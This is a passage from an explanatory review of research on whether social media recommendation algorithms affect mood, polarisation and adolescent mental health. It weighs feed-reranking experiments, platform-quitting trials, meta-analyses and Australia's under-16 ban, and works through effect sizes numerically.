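The "ordinary" feed in 2020 was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less content from untrustworthy sources in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the emergency changes cut the untrustworthy share of news views by about 24%. If that applied to the whole experiment, the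 normal algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed:

1 − (0.59 ÷ 0.76) = 0.22

The two figures are based on different definitions of untrustworthy content and cover different periods, so this is only a rough correction. It affects the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation more than it affects the null result on polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying its algorithm could change the algorithm to make itself look better.

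Meta's role is also a concern. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what they published, but Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence, said that Meta had influenced the agenda. He also called the research rigorous. UTS adds that participants in the misinformation experiment were volunteers, who may differ from other users.

It is also uncertain whether breaking a political filter bubble would help. Field experiments that increased people's exposure to the other party have found both decreases and increases in polarisation.

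The evidence makes it unlikely that recommenders quickly polarise large numbers of adults by showing them content from their own side. It doesn't rule out slower effects, effects on small groups, or an algorithm that pushes many people in one direction, as X's did.

### From opinions to moods

Moods change much faster than political opinions or party identity. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, opinions about current issues may shift faster than party identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. In Kelly and Sharot's experiment, mood differed after people had read just two web pages. A feed could therefore make someone miserable several times a week without changing their views on immigration over three months.

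The positive result on X is also hard to apply to mood, because moods fade faster than opinions. An opinion can last without reinforcement, and an account keeps supplying posts once a user follows it, but a bad mood after a sad video may pass within hours.

The X study also measured wellbeing and found no significant effect. The estimated effect of switching to the algorithm was a worsening of 0.03 SD, with a margin of error from a slight improvement to a worsening of about 0.1 SD. A survey at the end of seven weeks would also miss most short-lived changes in mood.

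The findings about exposure carry over better to mental health content, because a recommender can learn from how long people watch a video, whether it is about tax or heartbreak. But the amount of each kind of content may differ. Politics made up about 7% of the typical Facebook feed, so an experiment could remove little. In the UCLA audit, mental health videos made up as much as 45% of what engaged TikTok accounts saw, though some of those videos may have been mislabeled. Halving that share would change far more of what a person sees in a day than removing three or four political posts.

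Researchers could adapt the YouTube forgetting test to find out how long sad videos stay in a feed after someone moves on to other topics. Experiments on how switching to a chronological feed affects mood should also record whom people follow. A teenager who followed a dozen accounts about heartbreak during a bad month would still see their posts in a chronological feed, so a null result might only mean that the feed had hardly changed.

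## Experiments that changed the feed and measured feelings

A real feed mixes upsetting posts with jokes, football and friends' holiday photos, so changing its ranking might affect mood much less than the very negative web pages in Kelly and Sharot's experiment did. Several teams have changed or compared what people saw on social media and recorded how they felt.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

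For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer posts with positive words in their news feeds and others fewer posts with negative words, without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random, so a shorter feed can't explain the results.

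The researchers used software to count the positive and negative words in users' own posts, and did not ask anyone about their mood. According to *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts did the opposite.

In an experiment this large, a result can be statistically solid even if the difference has no practical importance and is far too small for anyone reading those posts to notice. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 170,000 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

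Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread between people online without their awareness. But the words people post are a poor measure of mood. People may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact when several friends have shared bad news, or join in their friends' celebrations while feeling miserable. Counting words also gives the wrong result for phrases such as "not happy", and it can't measure the mood of people who read without posting.

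In a passage quoted by the website Science-Based Medicine, the researchers defended the method by noting that such word counts correlate with people's own reports of their wellbeing and with physical measures of it. These correlations offer some support, but they don't guarantee that a tiny change in wording reflects a change in feeling.

The experiment is now better known for the dispute over consent than for its findings. The researchers argued that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy counted as informed consent. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that nobody outside the company had properly reviewed the ethics. The journal's editors at PNAS then issued a rare *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

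In the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, the editors pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US government's standard for research on people. The journal's own policy requires it. The editors stood by their decision to publish, but were concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

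Researchers have since found ways to run such experiments with volunteers. A browser extension can rearrange a volunteer's feed without the platform's help. The sample is narrower, though, because participants must use social media on a computer and be willing to install research software.

### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used such an extension to ask people about their emotions while they scrolled. The paper is the early version of the reranking study on X that *Science* published in 2025.

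The team recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, during the election campaign. A language model checked the political posts in their feeds for eight features, such as dislike of the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added hostile posts to other people's. Each change had a control group.

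Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day. Adding more raised exposure by 23%, or about four posts a day.

| Scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

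All of these changes were statistically significant. Neither treatment affected how calm or excited people felt. Piccardi and colleagues report the results in points, not SDs. If people's answers had an SD of 25 points, a 5-point change in anger would be 0.2 SD.

Surprisingly, adding four hostile posts a day changed anger as much as removing 15, perhaps because of where the questions appeared. The extension put each question in the feed next to the place where it had moved or added a hostile post. When it moved hostile posts down, only the control group had just scrolled past one when answering. When it added hostile posts, only the treatment group had. In both cases, the comparison was largely between people who had just passed a hostile post and people who hadn't, and the number of such posts earlier in the day may have mattered little. The added posts were also among the most hostile available,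 which could have made up for their small number.

The day after the experiment, participants rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. Neither treatment had a significant effect on these ratings, and Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effects on emotion were short-lived.

That is plausible, but the survey asked about the week in which the feeds were different. If people had often been less angry that week, their answers should have reflected it, even if the anger never lasted until the next day. Perhaps the differences were too brief to remember. The survey may also have been too imprecise to detect them. In the group with fewer hostile posts, the estimated change in anger was −0.12 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.26 to +0.02.

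### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared whole feeds instead of moving one kind of post. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order, rated how each tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

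| Difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets | SD |
|---|---|
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |

The algorithm's tweets provoked more of every emotion than the chronological ones did, especially anger. The team had expected the algorithm's selections to make people happier and less angry, assuming that platforms choose algorithms that keep users coming back. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.37 SD, and participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18 SD).

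It isn't clear which engagement signals cause tweets like these to rank highly. In Piccardi's experiment, users liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they saw and 5.2% of other political posts, so likes alone would not rank hostile posts above other political posts. Twitter's algorithm also predicted other responses, including replies and whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. People may reply to a post, or keep looking at it, because it makes them angry.

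Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They kept the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's feed did.

Part of this improvement comes from the method. Within a minute or so, the same person rated each tweet for happiness and for whether they wanted more like it, and people usually want more of what they enjoy. A real platform would have to predict these preferences for posts the user hasn't seen yet. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which partly explains why it was more pleasant.

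If the method were applied to mental health, it would depend on what unhappy people say they want. The depressed students in Millgram's picture experiment wanted happiness far more than their choices suggested, so a feed based on their stated wishes might be more cheerful than one based on their behaviour. But some of the British teenagers Winstone's team interviewed valued videos about other people's distress and would presumably have asked for more of them.

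Participants rated single tweets, and those ratings can't simply be added up to measure mood. A person who reads one infuriating tweet and nine dull ones may end up angrier than a person who reads ten mildly annoying ones. Participants also had to stop and answer questions about every tweet, whereas people can normally scroll past. The team collected each feed at one point in time, so the study can't show whether the anger lasts.

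### A week of positive or negative videos

Experimental evidence on short video is much scarcer. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content in short video scenarios* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires, viewing behaviour and EEG recordings to study people before and after a week of videos that leaned strongly positive or strongly negative.

Participants' "sentiment scores" fell after the negative videos (r = 0.48) and rose after the positive ones (r = 0.31). By the usual rule of thumb, an r of 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. These effect sizes can't be compared directly with differences in SDs, but the effects appear to be much stronger than those on Facebook.

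The evidence for the positive videos is weak, since the p-value was 0.046. It also hints at the size of the study. Researchers often calculate r for small samples as z ÷ √N, where z is the test statistic and N is the number of measurements. A p-value of 0.046 corresponds to a z of about 2.0, so if Du and colleagues used this formula,

N = (2.0 ÷ 0.31)² ≈ 42

With so few measurements, the published figures probably overstate the true effects.

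The brain recordings identified who had watched the slanted videos better than the questionnaires or viewing behaviour did. A week of gloomy videos may therefore affect people in ways they don't report. Such an effect isn't necessarily harmful, because a week of learning chess would presumably change brain activity too.

The study is useful because, unlike Leung's pilot study, it doesn't rely on feeds shaped by participants' own past choices. But a week of videos selected for one emotional direction is more concentrated than what most people get from a recommender. Even the engaged accounts in the UCLA audit received mental health videos less than half the time, and many of those videos were not sad.

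### Months of altered feeds

The longest of these experiments also has the most direct measure of wellbeing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. Jonathan Stray, who led the work, also helped develop the feedback-loop model with three causal arrows.

The 9,386 participants kept their ordinary feeds or got one of five new rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties. The team measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often people have felt, for example, cheerful, calm or rested in the past two weeks. It also asked about experiences on the platforms, such as whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively.

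| Change to the feed | Wellbeing (SD) | Experience of the platforms (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | +0.003 | −0.016 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.016 | −0.068 |
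| All five combined | −0.003 | −0.038 |

None of the effects on wellbeing was statistically significant. The combined estimate has a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm from these changes was at most very small.

The new rankings made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, mainly when they added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because adding news removed nothing, and replacing political posts with ones meant to interest both parties didn't clearly worsen their experience.

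The team also tried to measure short-lived feelings, as Piccardi's team did, by occasionally asking people in the feed whether reading the platform that day made them "angry, sad, or disgusted". They found no effect, but they received only 2,297 answers, and the margin of error was about 35 times as large as the estimate. So this result doesn't contradict the effects on anger and sadness in the shorter study.

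Participants' use of social media on other devices is a bigger problem for the main result. The extension worked only on computers and recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day on the three platforms. Yet just over half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For many of them, the experiment probably changed less than a tenth of what they saw on social media.

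If reranking everything a person sees on social media improved their wellbeing by 0.2 SD, and the effect were proportional to the amount changed, reranking a tenth of it would improve wellbeing by 0.02 SD, which is well within the margin of error. By contrast, Piccardi's team told participants to use X every day on a computer, and they did so for an average of 44 minutes.

The experiment's surveys also covered a shorter period than its records of behaviour. Only 3,739 participants completed the last survey in mid-January, three to four months after the changes began.

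### Less hostile content or less personalisation

If feeds make people feel bad, a platform could rank upsetting posts lower, or stop ranking by predicted engagement and show posts in time order. The table compares the evidence for the two approaches, including the wellbeing result from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

| | Feelings in the moment | Wellbeing later |
|---|---|---|
| Push hostile or toxic posts down | Anger about 5 points lower out of 100, sadness 4 points lower, no change in calm or excitement (Piccardi and colleagues) | No clear change after up to four months: +0.003 SD (Stray and colleagues) |
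| Show posts in time order | Anger 0.27 SD lower per tweet, but happiness also 0.12 SD lower (Milli and colleagues) | No clear change after seven weeks: about 0.03 SD better than after switching to the algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) |

For immediate feelings, ranking hostile posts lower looks slightly better than ordering the feed by time, because it reduced anger without any detectable loss of positive feelings. A time-ordered feed seems to give people less to be angry about but also less to enjoy. However, none of these teams compared the two approaches directly on the same scale, and neither has clearly improved wellbeing in these trials.

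The simulated feed in Milli's study was just as personalised as Twitter's, but it provoked less anger and more happiness because it relied on what people said they wanted instead of what they clicked on. If this result holds up on a real platform, the problem is more the use of engagement signals than personalisation itself.

Most of this evidence is about adults reading political posts. Hostile posts are easier to judge than sad ones, since nearly everyone would recognise a threat against their neighbours, but a video about grief may comfort one viewer and upset another. The results for anger on X are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if TikTok showed a depressed 15-year-old fewer videos about loneliness.

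### Whether the effects build up

A feedback loop can make someone steadily more unhappy only if each dip in mood affects what they see next. These experiments mostly prevented that, because the researchers decided in advance which posts to move, add or remove, and applied the same rule whatever a participant's mood. This is the right way to isolate the third link, from content to mood, but it doesn't measure how fast the effect would grow in a loop through all the links.

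The control groups' feedback loops continued, because their feeds kept learning from their behaviour as usual. If those loops were steadily making people unhappier through toxic posts, the gap in happiness between them and the group shown fewer toxic posts should have grown over the months. Stray and colleagues surveyed people in the week before the November election and again in January, but report a single average effect across both surveys, so readers can't tell whether the gap grew.

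Their result still limits how much such effects can build up. Suppose that having fewer toxic posts improves mood by 0.02 SD each day, and that 90% of any improvement carries over to the next day. The total would approach

0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 SD

within about a month. The estimate for moving toxic posts down has a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, so the experiment would have detected an improvement of 0.2 SD, assuming that the wellbeing questionnaire tracks mood closely. If only half carried over, the total would level off at 0.04 SD, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Strong accumulation from toxic posts on these platforms is therefore unlikely at this daily dose, but weak accumulation is not. Someone who watches sad videos on a phone for two hours a night gets a very different dose.

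To observe the feedback loop, researchers would need to know how people feel from day to day and what their feeds show them afterwards. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, which is more than enough data on what the feeds showed. They could check whether a person's feed became more upsetting after a day when that person reported feeling angry, sad or disgusted. But there were only 2,297 such reports, so most participants could not have answered the question about their feelings even once.

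## How large the effect on mental health is

Wellbeing barely changed over weeks or months in the trials that reranked feeds. The public argument about lasting harm is based mostly on evidence about how much people use social media and what happens when they stop, rather than on these trials.

### Small correlations in large surveys

The current debate largely began in 2019, when the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 350,000 adolescents. Researchers using such surveys have to decide, for instance, which questions count as wellbeing and whether to adjust for family income, and they can often find a combination of choices that gives the answer they want. Orben and Przybylski ran a very large number of defensible combinations and reported all the results, a method called specification curve analysis. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing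 and performance* explains that they found a small negative association between digital technology use and wellbeing. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which is a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager 1 SD higher in technology use would score about 0.06 SD lower in wellbeing.

Later reviews that look at social media separately also find weak links. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that followed children over time. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression (margin of error 0.06 to 0.12), which accounts for 0.8% of the variation in depression. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) describes the pair's review of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24, which found only a very weak link between time on social media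 and symptoms of anxiety or depression.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a correlation of 0.09. Teague and colleagues call such differences small but meaningful, and compare them to the effects of physical inactivity or a poor diet. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, thinks effects this small may be just noise from flawed methods. Orben, in the same article, sees the result as a reason to protect children online, but adds that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media.

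Researchers adjusted only about a fifth of the effect sizes in the review for how the children were doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a link between use at 13 and depression at 14 may only mean that the children were already depressed at 13. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026) describes a Swedish team that made the adjustment. The team followed more than 3,000 young people for five years and found that time on social media did not predict their later mental health.

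The link also weakens with time. Teague and colleagues estimate it at 0.12 in studies that followed people for up to a year, 0.04 at one to three years and 0.03 beyond that, but they urge caution because they had little data for the comparison. If the harm built on itself, one might expect the link to grow. However, how much someone uses social media at 12 poorly predicts how much they use it at 16, which would weaken the link even if the harm were real.

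### How the same data can look alarming

Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, the best-known advocates of the view that social media has seriously harmed teenagers, object to judging the harm by correlations. With two co-authors, they replied to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries and found no meaningful link. Their reply, *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), reports that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed in the diary paper's main dataset, and that the pattern was especially clear among girls.

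Heavy users of social media can be more than twice as likely as light users to have high levels of depressive symptoms, even when the correlation between use and symptoms is tiny. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve, 10% of all teenagers score above a cut-off, and the correlation is 0.15. About 7% of light users (1 SD below average use) will be above the cut-off, compared with about 16% of heavy users (2 SD above average). Yet use accounts for only about 2% of the variation in symptoms, because most teenagers' use is near the average and their symptoms differ for many other reasons.

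The two camps disagree partly about which number to report. The doubling is more useful to a parent wondering whether a heavy user is at higher risk, but it is no better than the correlation as evidence that social media caused the depression.

Other objections suggest that the published correlations are too low. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* points out that several of the studies with small effects counted television, which has a weaker link to wellbeing than digital media. Teenagers who use no technology are often slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day, so a straight line fitted to the data understates the decline in wellbeing at high use. Some researchers also adjusted for things like physical activity. If social media does harm by replacing exercise, this adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate.

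Comparisons of heavy and light users give larger figures. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne through annual surveys. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more people per 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. If 20% of the light users had high symptoms, the difference would be about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

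A survey in Bradford, England, illustrates what a small effect would mean for a school. In *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, 10.7% of students had symptoms of anxiety and depression above a clinical threshold. The researchers estimated that limiting social media to three hours a day would lower the share to 9.45%, or about 13 fewer students in a school of 1,000. If symptoms follow a bell curve, this is a shift of only 0.07 SD. The estimate comes from a survey at one point in time, however, and the limit would help those 13 students only if the hours were causing their symptoms.

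### Paying people to quit

Trials in which people leave a platform avoid the problem of whether platform use or poor mental health came first. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. In 2020 they reported that wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, which was part of the research with Meta on the 2020 election. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups knew the study was about quitting,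 it is less likely that people in the six-week group reported feeling better just because they thought they should.

Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was statistically significant (p = 0.016) before the team corrected for the many outcomes it tested, but not after. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

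They also estimated the effects from the same data with standard methods that ignore the random assignment, and the results were wrong in unpredictable directions. The small correlations and the doubled risks both come from this kind of comparison, so this is a problem for both camps.

The trial measured the effect of only a partial break from social media. Participants moved most of the time they would have spent on Facebook, and all of the time they would have spent on Instagram, to other smartphone apps. Someone who replaced Instagram with TikTok would have spent that time with another recommender system.

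Smaller trials generally find more benefit. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* combines 35 experiments, most of which lasted one to three weeks. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combines ten experiments, and *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 articles. The three reviews probably share many trials. The table gives their estimates in Hedges' g, the difference measured in SDs with a small correction for sample size.

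| | People | Outcome | Improvement (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 | Depressive symptoms | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 | Anxiety symptoms | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| May and colleagues | 1,491 | Depressive symptoms | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | Subjective wellbeing | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |

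These figures are about three to six times those from the 2020 election trial. One reason may be that the 35 experiments had about 200 people each. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, so trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, and those that don't may never be published. May and colleagues adjusted for unpublished results, but that can't remove the influence of participants' expectations. People who give up social media for a trial know they have done so, and many will expect to feel better.

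The election trial's figures may also be too low. Its participants gave up one app, while people in some smaller trials cut down on all social media. Its comparison group had also taken a week off from the app.

*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) reviews trials in which people gave up social media for between a day and nearly a month. Unlike some other reviews, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and longer breaks worked no better than short ones, according to PsyPost.

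In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch criticise an earlier review, which had found no clear benefit, for averaging short and long trials together. They argue that people who quit for a few days mainly feel withdrawal, which hides the benefit of staying away for weeks. The newer evidence is mixed. Among the 35 experiments, longer ones had larger effects on depressive symptoms, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by length.

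A recent attempt to replicate a 2018 trial also failed. In the original trial, limiting social media reduced loneliness, and it reduced depressive symptoms among participants who started with many. In the replication, young adults who cut back did not report greater improvements in wellbeing than those who carried on as normal, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

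Haidt also objects that these trials change one person's social media use at a time. A teenager who quits alone may miss out on jokes and invitations while their friends are still online. If everyone quit together, they might see more of each other in person. The effect of social media on a whole generation could therefore be much larger than any trial with scattered individuals would show.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, come closest to testing this. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages from 2004, so for a while some had it and others didn't. They compared the changes in students' mental health:

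effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges still without it

The study found an effect of about 0.085 standard deviations (SD) on an index of poor mental health. To illustrate with invented figures, the effect would be this size if symptoms rose by 0.10 SD at the first group of colleges and by 0.015 SD at the second. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

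The comparison is valid only if the two groups of colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook. That isn't certain, because Harvard and other selective universities got it first.

The result, 0.085 SD, is about the same size as the benefit of quitting in the 2018 trial, though people often cite it as evidence of a large effect. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook at the time had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, so the result can't be evidence about recommender systems. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with others, which doesn't require an algorithm.

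Haidt also argues from timing, since teenagers' mental health worsened in many countries as smartphones and social media spread. In Australia, the share of 16- to 24-year-olds with a mental disorder rose from 26% in 2007 to 39% in 2022, according to figures that Cotton and Gleeson quote. In the United States, one index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, a change that Allcott and colleagues compare with their own results.

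An effect of 0.041 SD, the estimate for leaving Instagram, would be about 11% of that decline, and an effect of 0.085 SD would be about 23%. For social media to explain most of the decline, its effect on teenagers as a group would have to be several times larger than these estimates. It could be that large, because the estimates come from adults and college students, and none covers a whole adolescence with TikTok. But the timing of the decline isn't enough to establish this, because many other things changed in the same years.

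### Five years of compulsive use and depression

Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues studied loss of control over use instead of time spent. In a 2026 paper in *Pediatrics*, they found that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. They found no similar cycle for anxiety.

The study Dolan describes followed 11,279 participants, who were 12 years old on average at the start, through five annual assessments. Those with social media accounts answered six questions, such as how often they thought about social media or tried and failed to cut back, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"). Most reported little trouble, with average scores of 1.86 to 2.10. Parents or caregivers reported the adolescents' symptoms.

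To find out which comes first, researchers often use a lagged model, which tests whether one thing predicts a later change in another. Palo Alto University's *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* describes the version that the team used in a 2025 study of the same cohort. It first separates each teenager's usual level from temporary ups and downs, so that a generally unhappy teenager who is always online does not count as evidence. It then links the ups and downs across years:

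depression next year = a × depression this year + b × use this year

use next year = c × use this year + d × depression this year

If b and d are both positive, each problem tends to follow the other. In the 2025 study, which measured time spent, b was 0.07 in one pair of years and 0.09 in the next, but depressive symptoms did not predict later use. So after a year in which a teenager's use was 1 SD above their own usual level, their symptoms were up to 0.09 SD higher. The cycle appeared for compulsive use but not for time spent, which suggests that low mood may affect how much control teenagers feel they have more than how long they spend online.

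Lagged models remove stable differences between people, but not the effects of problems that come and go. For example, suppose bullying lasts for two years, and 1 SD more of it raises both compulsive use and depressive symptoms by 0.3 SD in each year. Neither affects the other. All the correlations between use and symptoms, within a year or across years, are then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, as is the correlation between symptoms in the first year and the second. The model would estimate

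b = (0.09 − 0.09 × 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.09²) = 0.08

and would give the same value for d. The result would look like a cycle in which each problem makes the other worse, with effects about as large as those in the 2025 study, even though bullying had caused all of it.

The lack of a cycle for anxiety is weak evidence against this explanation. Bullying would presumably make teenagers anxious as well, but parents may notice sadness more easily than worry.

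The questions about compulsive use may also overlap with depression. One is about using social media to improve a bad mood, and another is about feeling irritable or restless without it. A depressed teenager might score higher on both without any change in how they use their phone. Annual surveys are also poorly suited to observing a loop in which mood and content might influence each other within hours.

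### First findings from Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A ban like this could test Haidt's argument about whole groups, because in principle everyone in a class has to leave together.

A University of Newcastle team surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before Australia's social media ban for under-16s and three months into it. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. Some used fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends or family.

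These findings are about use, not mental health, and with so little change there isn't much for a mental health survey to detect. If the ban made 10% of teenagers quit and each of them improved by 0.2 SD, the average would improve by 0.02 SD. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A null result in the next few years would therefore say little about what would happen if teenagers really did leave. The Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the Australian government on a longer evaluation, Nowak (2026) reports in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*

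The ban may still have affected recommendations. In a second study, account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, although eight in ten teenagers were still on social media after three months, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). A platform usually has less history to learn from when someone watches without an account, and a teenager using an older sister's account gets recommendations based partly on what the sister watches. Some teenagers may therefore spend as long online as before but with a weaker feedback loop, which researchers would miss if they only counted hours.

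### Time, access and content

Almost all of this evidence is limited as a test of the feedback loop, because the loop concerns which content people see. The surveys measure time spent or compulsive use, and the quitting trials and the ban change access. Two teenagers who each watch TikTok for two hours a day count as identical in a survey of screen time, even if one sees mostly football and the other mostly videos about self-harm.

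This could hide a much stronger effect. Suppose only distressing videos matter, and time spent watching them has a correlation of 0.3 with depressive symptoms. If total time on social media is only modestly correlated with time spent on these videos, also at 0.3, its correlation with symptoms will be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the figure in Teague's review. But the correlation could also be 0.09 if content made no difference and long hours did harm by reducing sleep, or if depressed teenagers spent more time online. Leung's small study, which linked symptoms to the videos in people's feeds after adjusting for screen time, is a reason to measure content but can't show which explanation is right.

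Research on short videos is closer to the kind of feed in question, but most of it hasn't measured content either. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (2025), led by the psychologist Lan Nguyen, combined 71 studies with about 98,000 participants. People who used short videos more heavily tended to have worse mental health. The correlation was −0.21, more than twice as strong as the link between social media and depression in Teague's review. It may be stronger partly because many of the studies measured addiction-like use, which tends to be more closely linked to distress than time spent watching is. Most also surveyed people only once, so unhappy people may have been turning to short videos for relief.

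Trials in which people quit a platform can't isolate the effect of the feed, because quitting removes everything at once. If avoiding distressing videos improved someone's mood by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) but losing touch with friends lowered it by 0.06 SD, the trial would show a benefit of only 0.04 SD. Removing just the distressing videos from the feed would then improve mood 2.5 times as much as quitting.

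### Average effects and harm to a minority

An average also combines people who may react very differently. Suppose social media harms 5% of users by 0.8 SD and has no effect on the rest:

average effect = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04 SD

This is almost exactly the Instagram result. The table compares it with a case in which everyone gets worse by 0.04 SD. In both cases, without social media, 10% of people would be above a cut-off for depressive symptoms.

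| | Everyone harmed by 0.04 SD | 5% harmed by 0.8 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Share of all users above the cut-off | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Share of the harmed 5% above the cut-off | – | 31% |
| Additional people above the cut-off per million users | 7,000 | 11,000 |

In the second case, 50,000 people in every million are seriously worse off, and their risk of being above the cut-off has tripled. Yet a researcher who looked only at the whole group would see almost the same result in both cases. The spread of scores would be only about 1.5% wider in the second case, which is hard to detect. If another 20% of users benefited by 0.2 SD, the average effect would be zero, even though 5% were seriously harmed.

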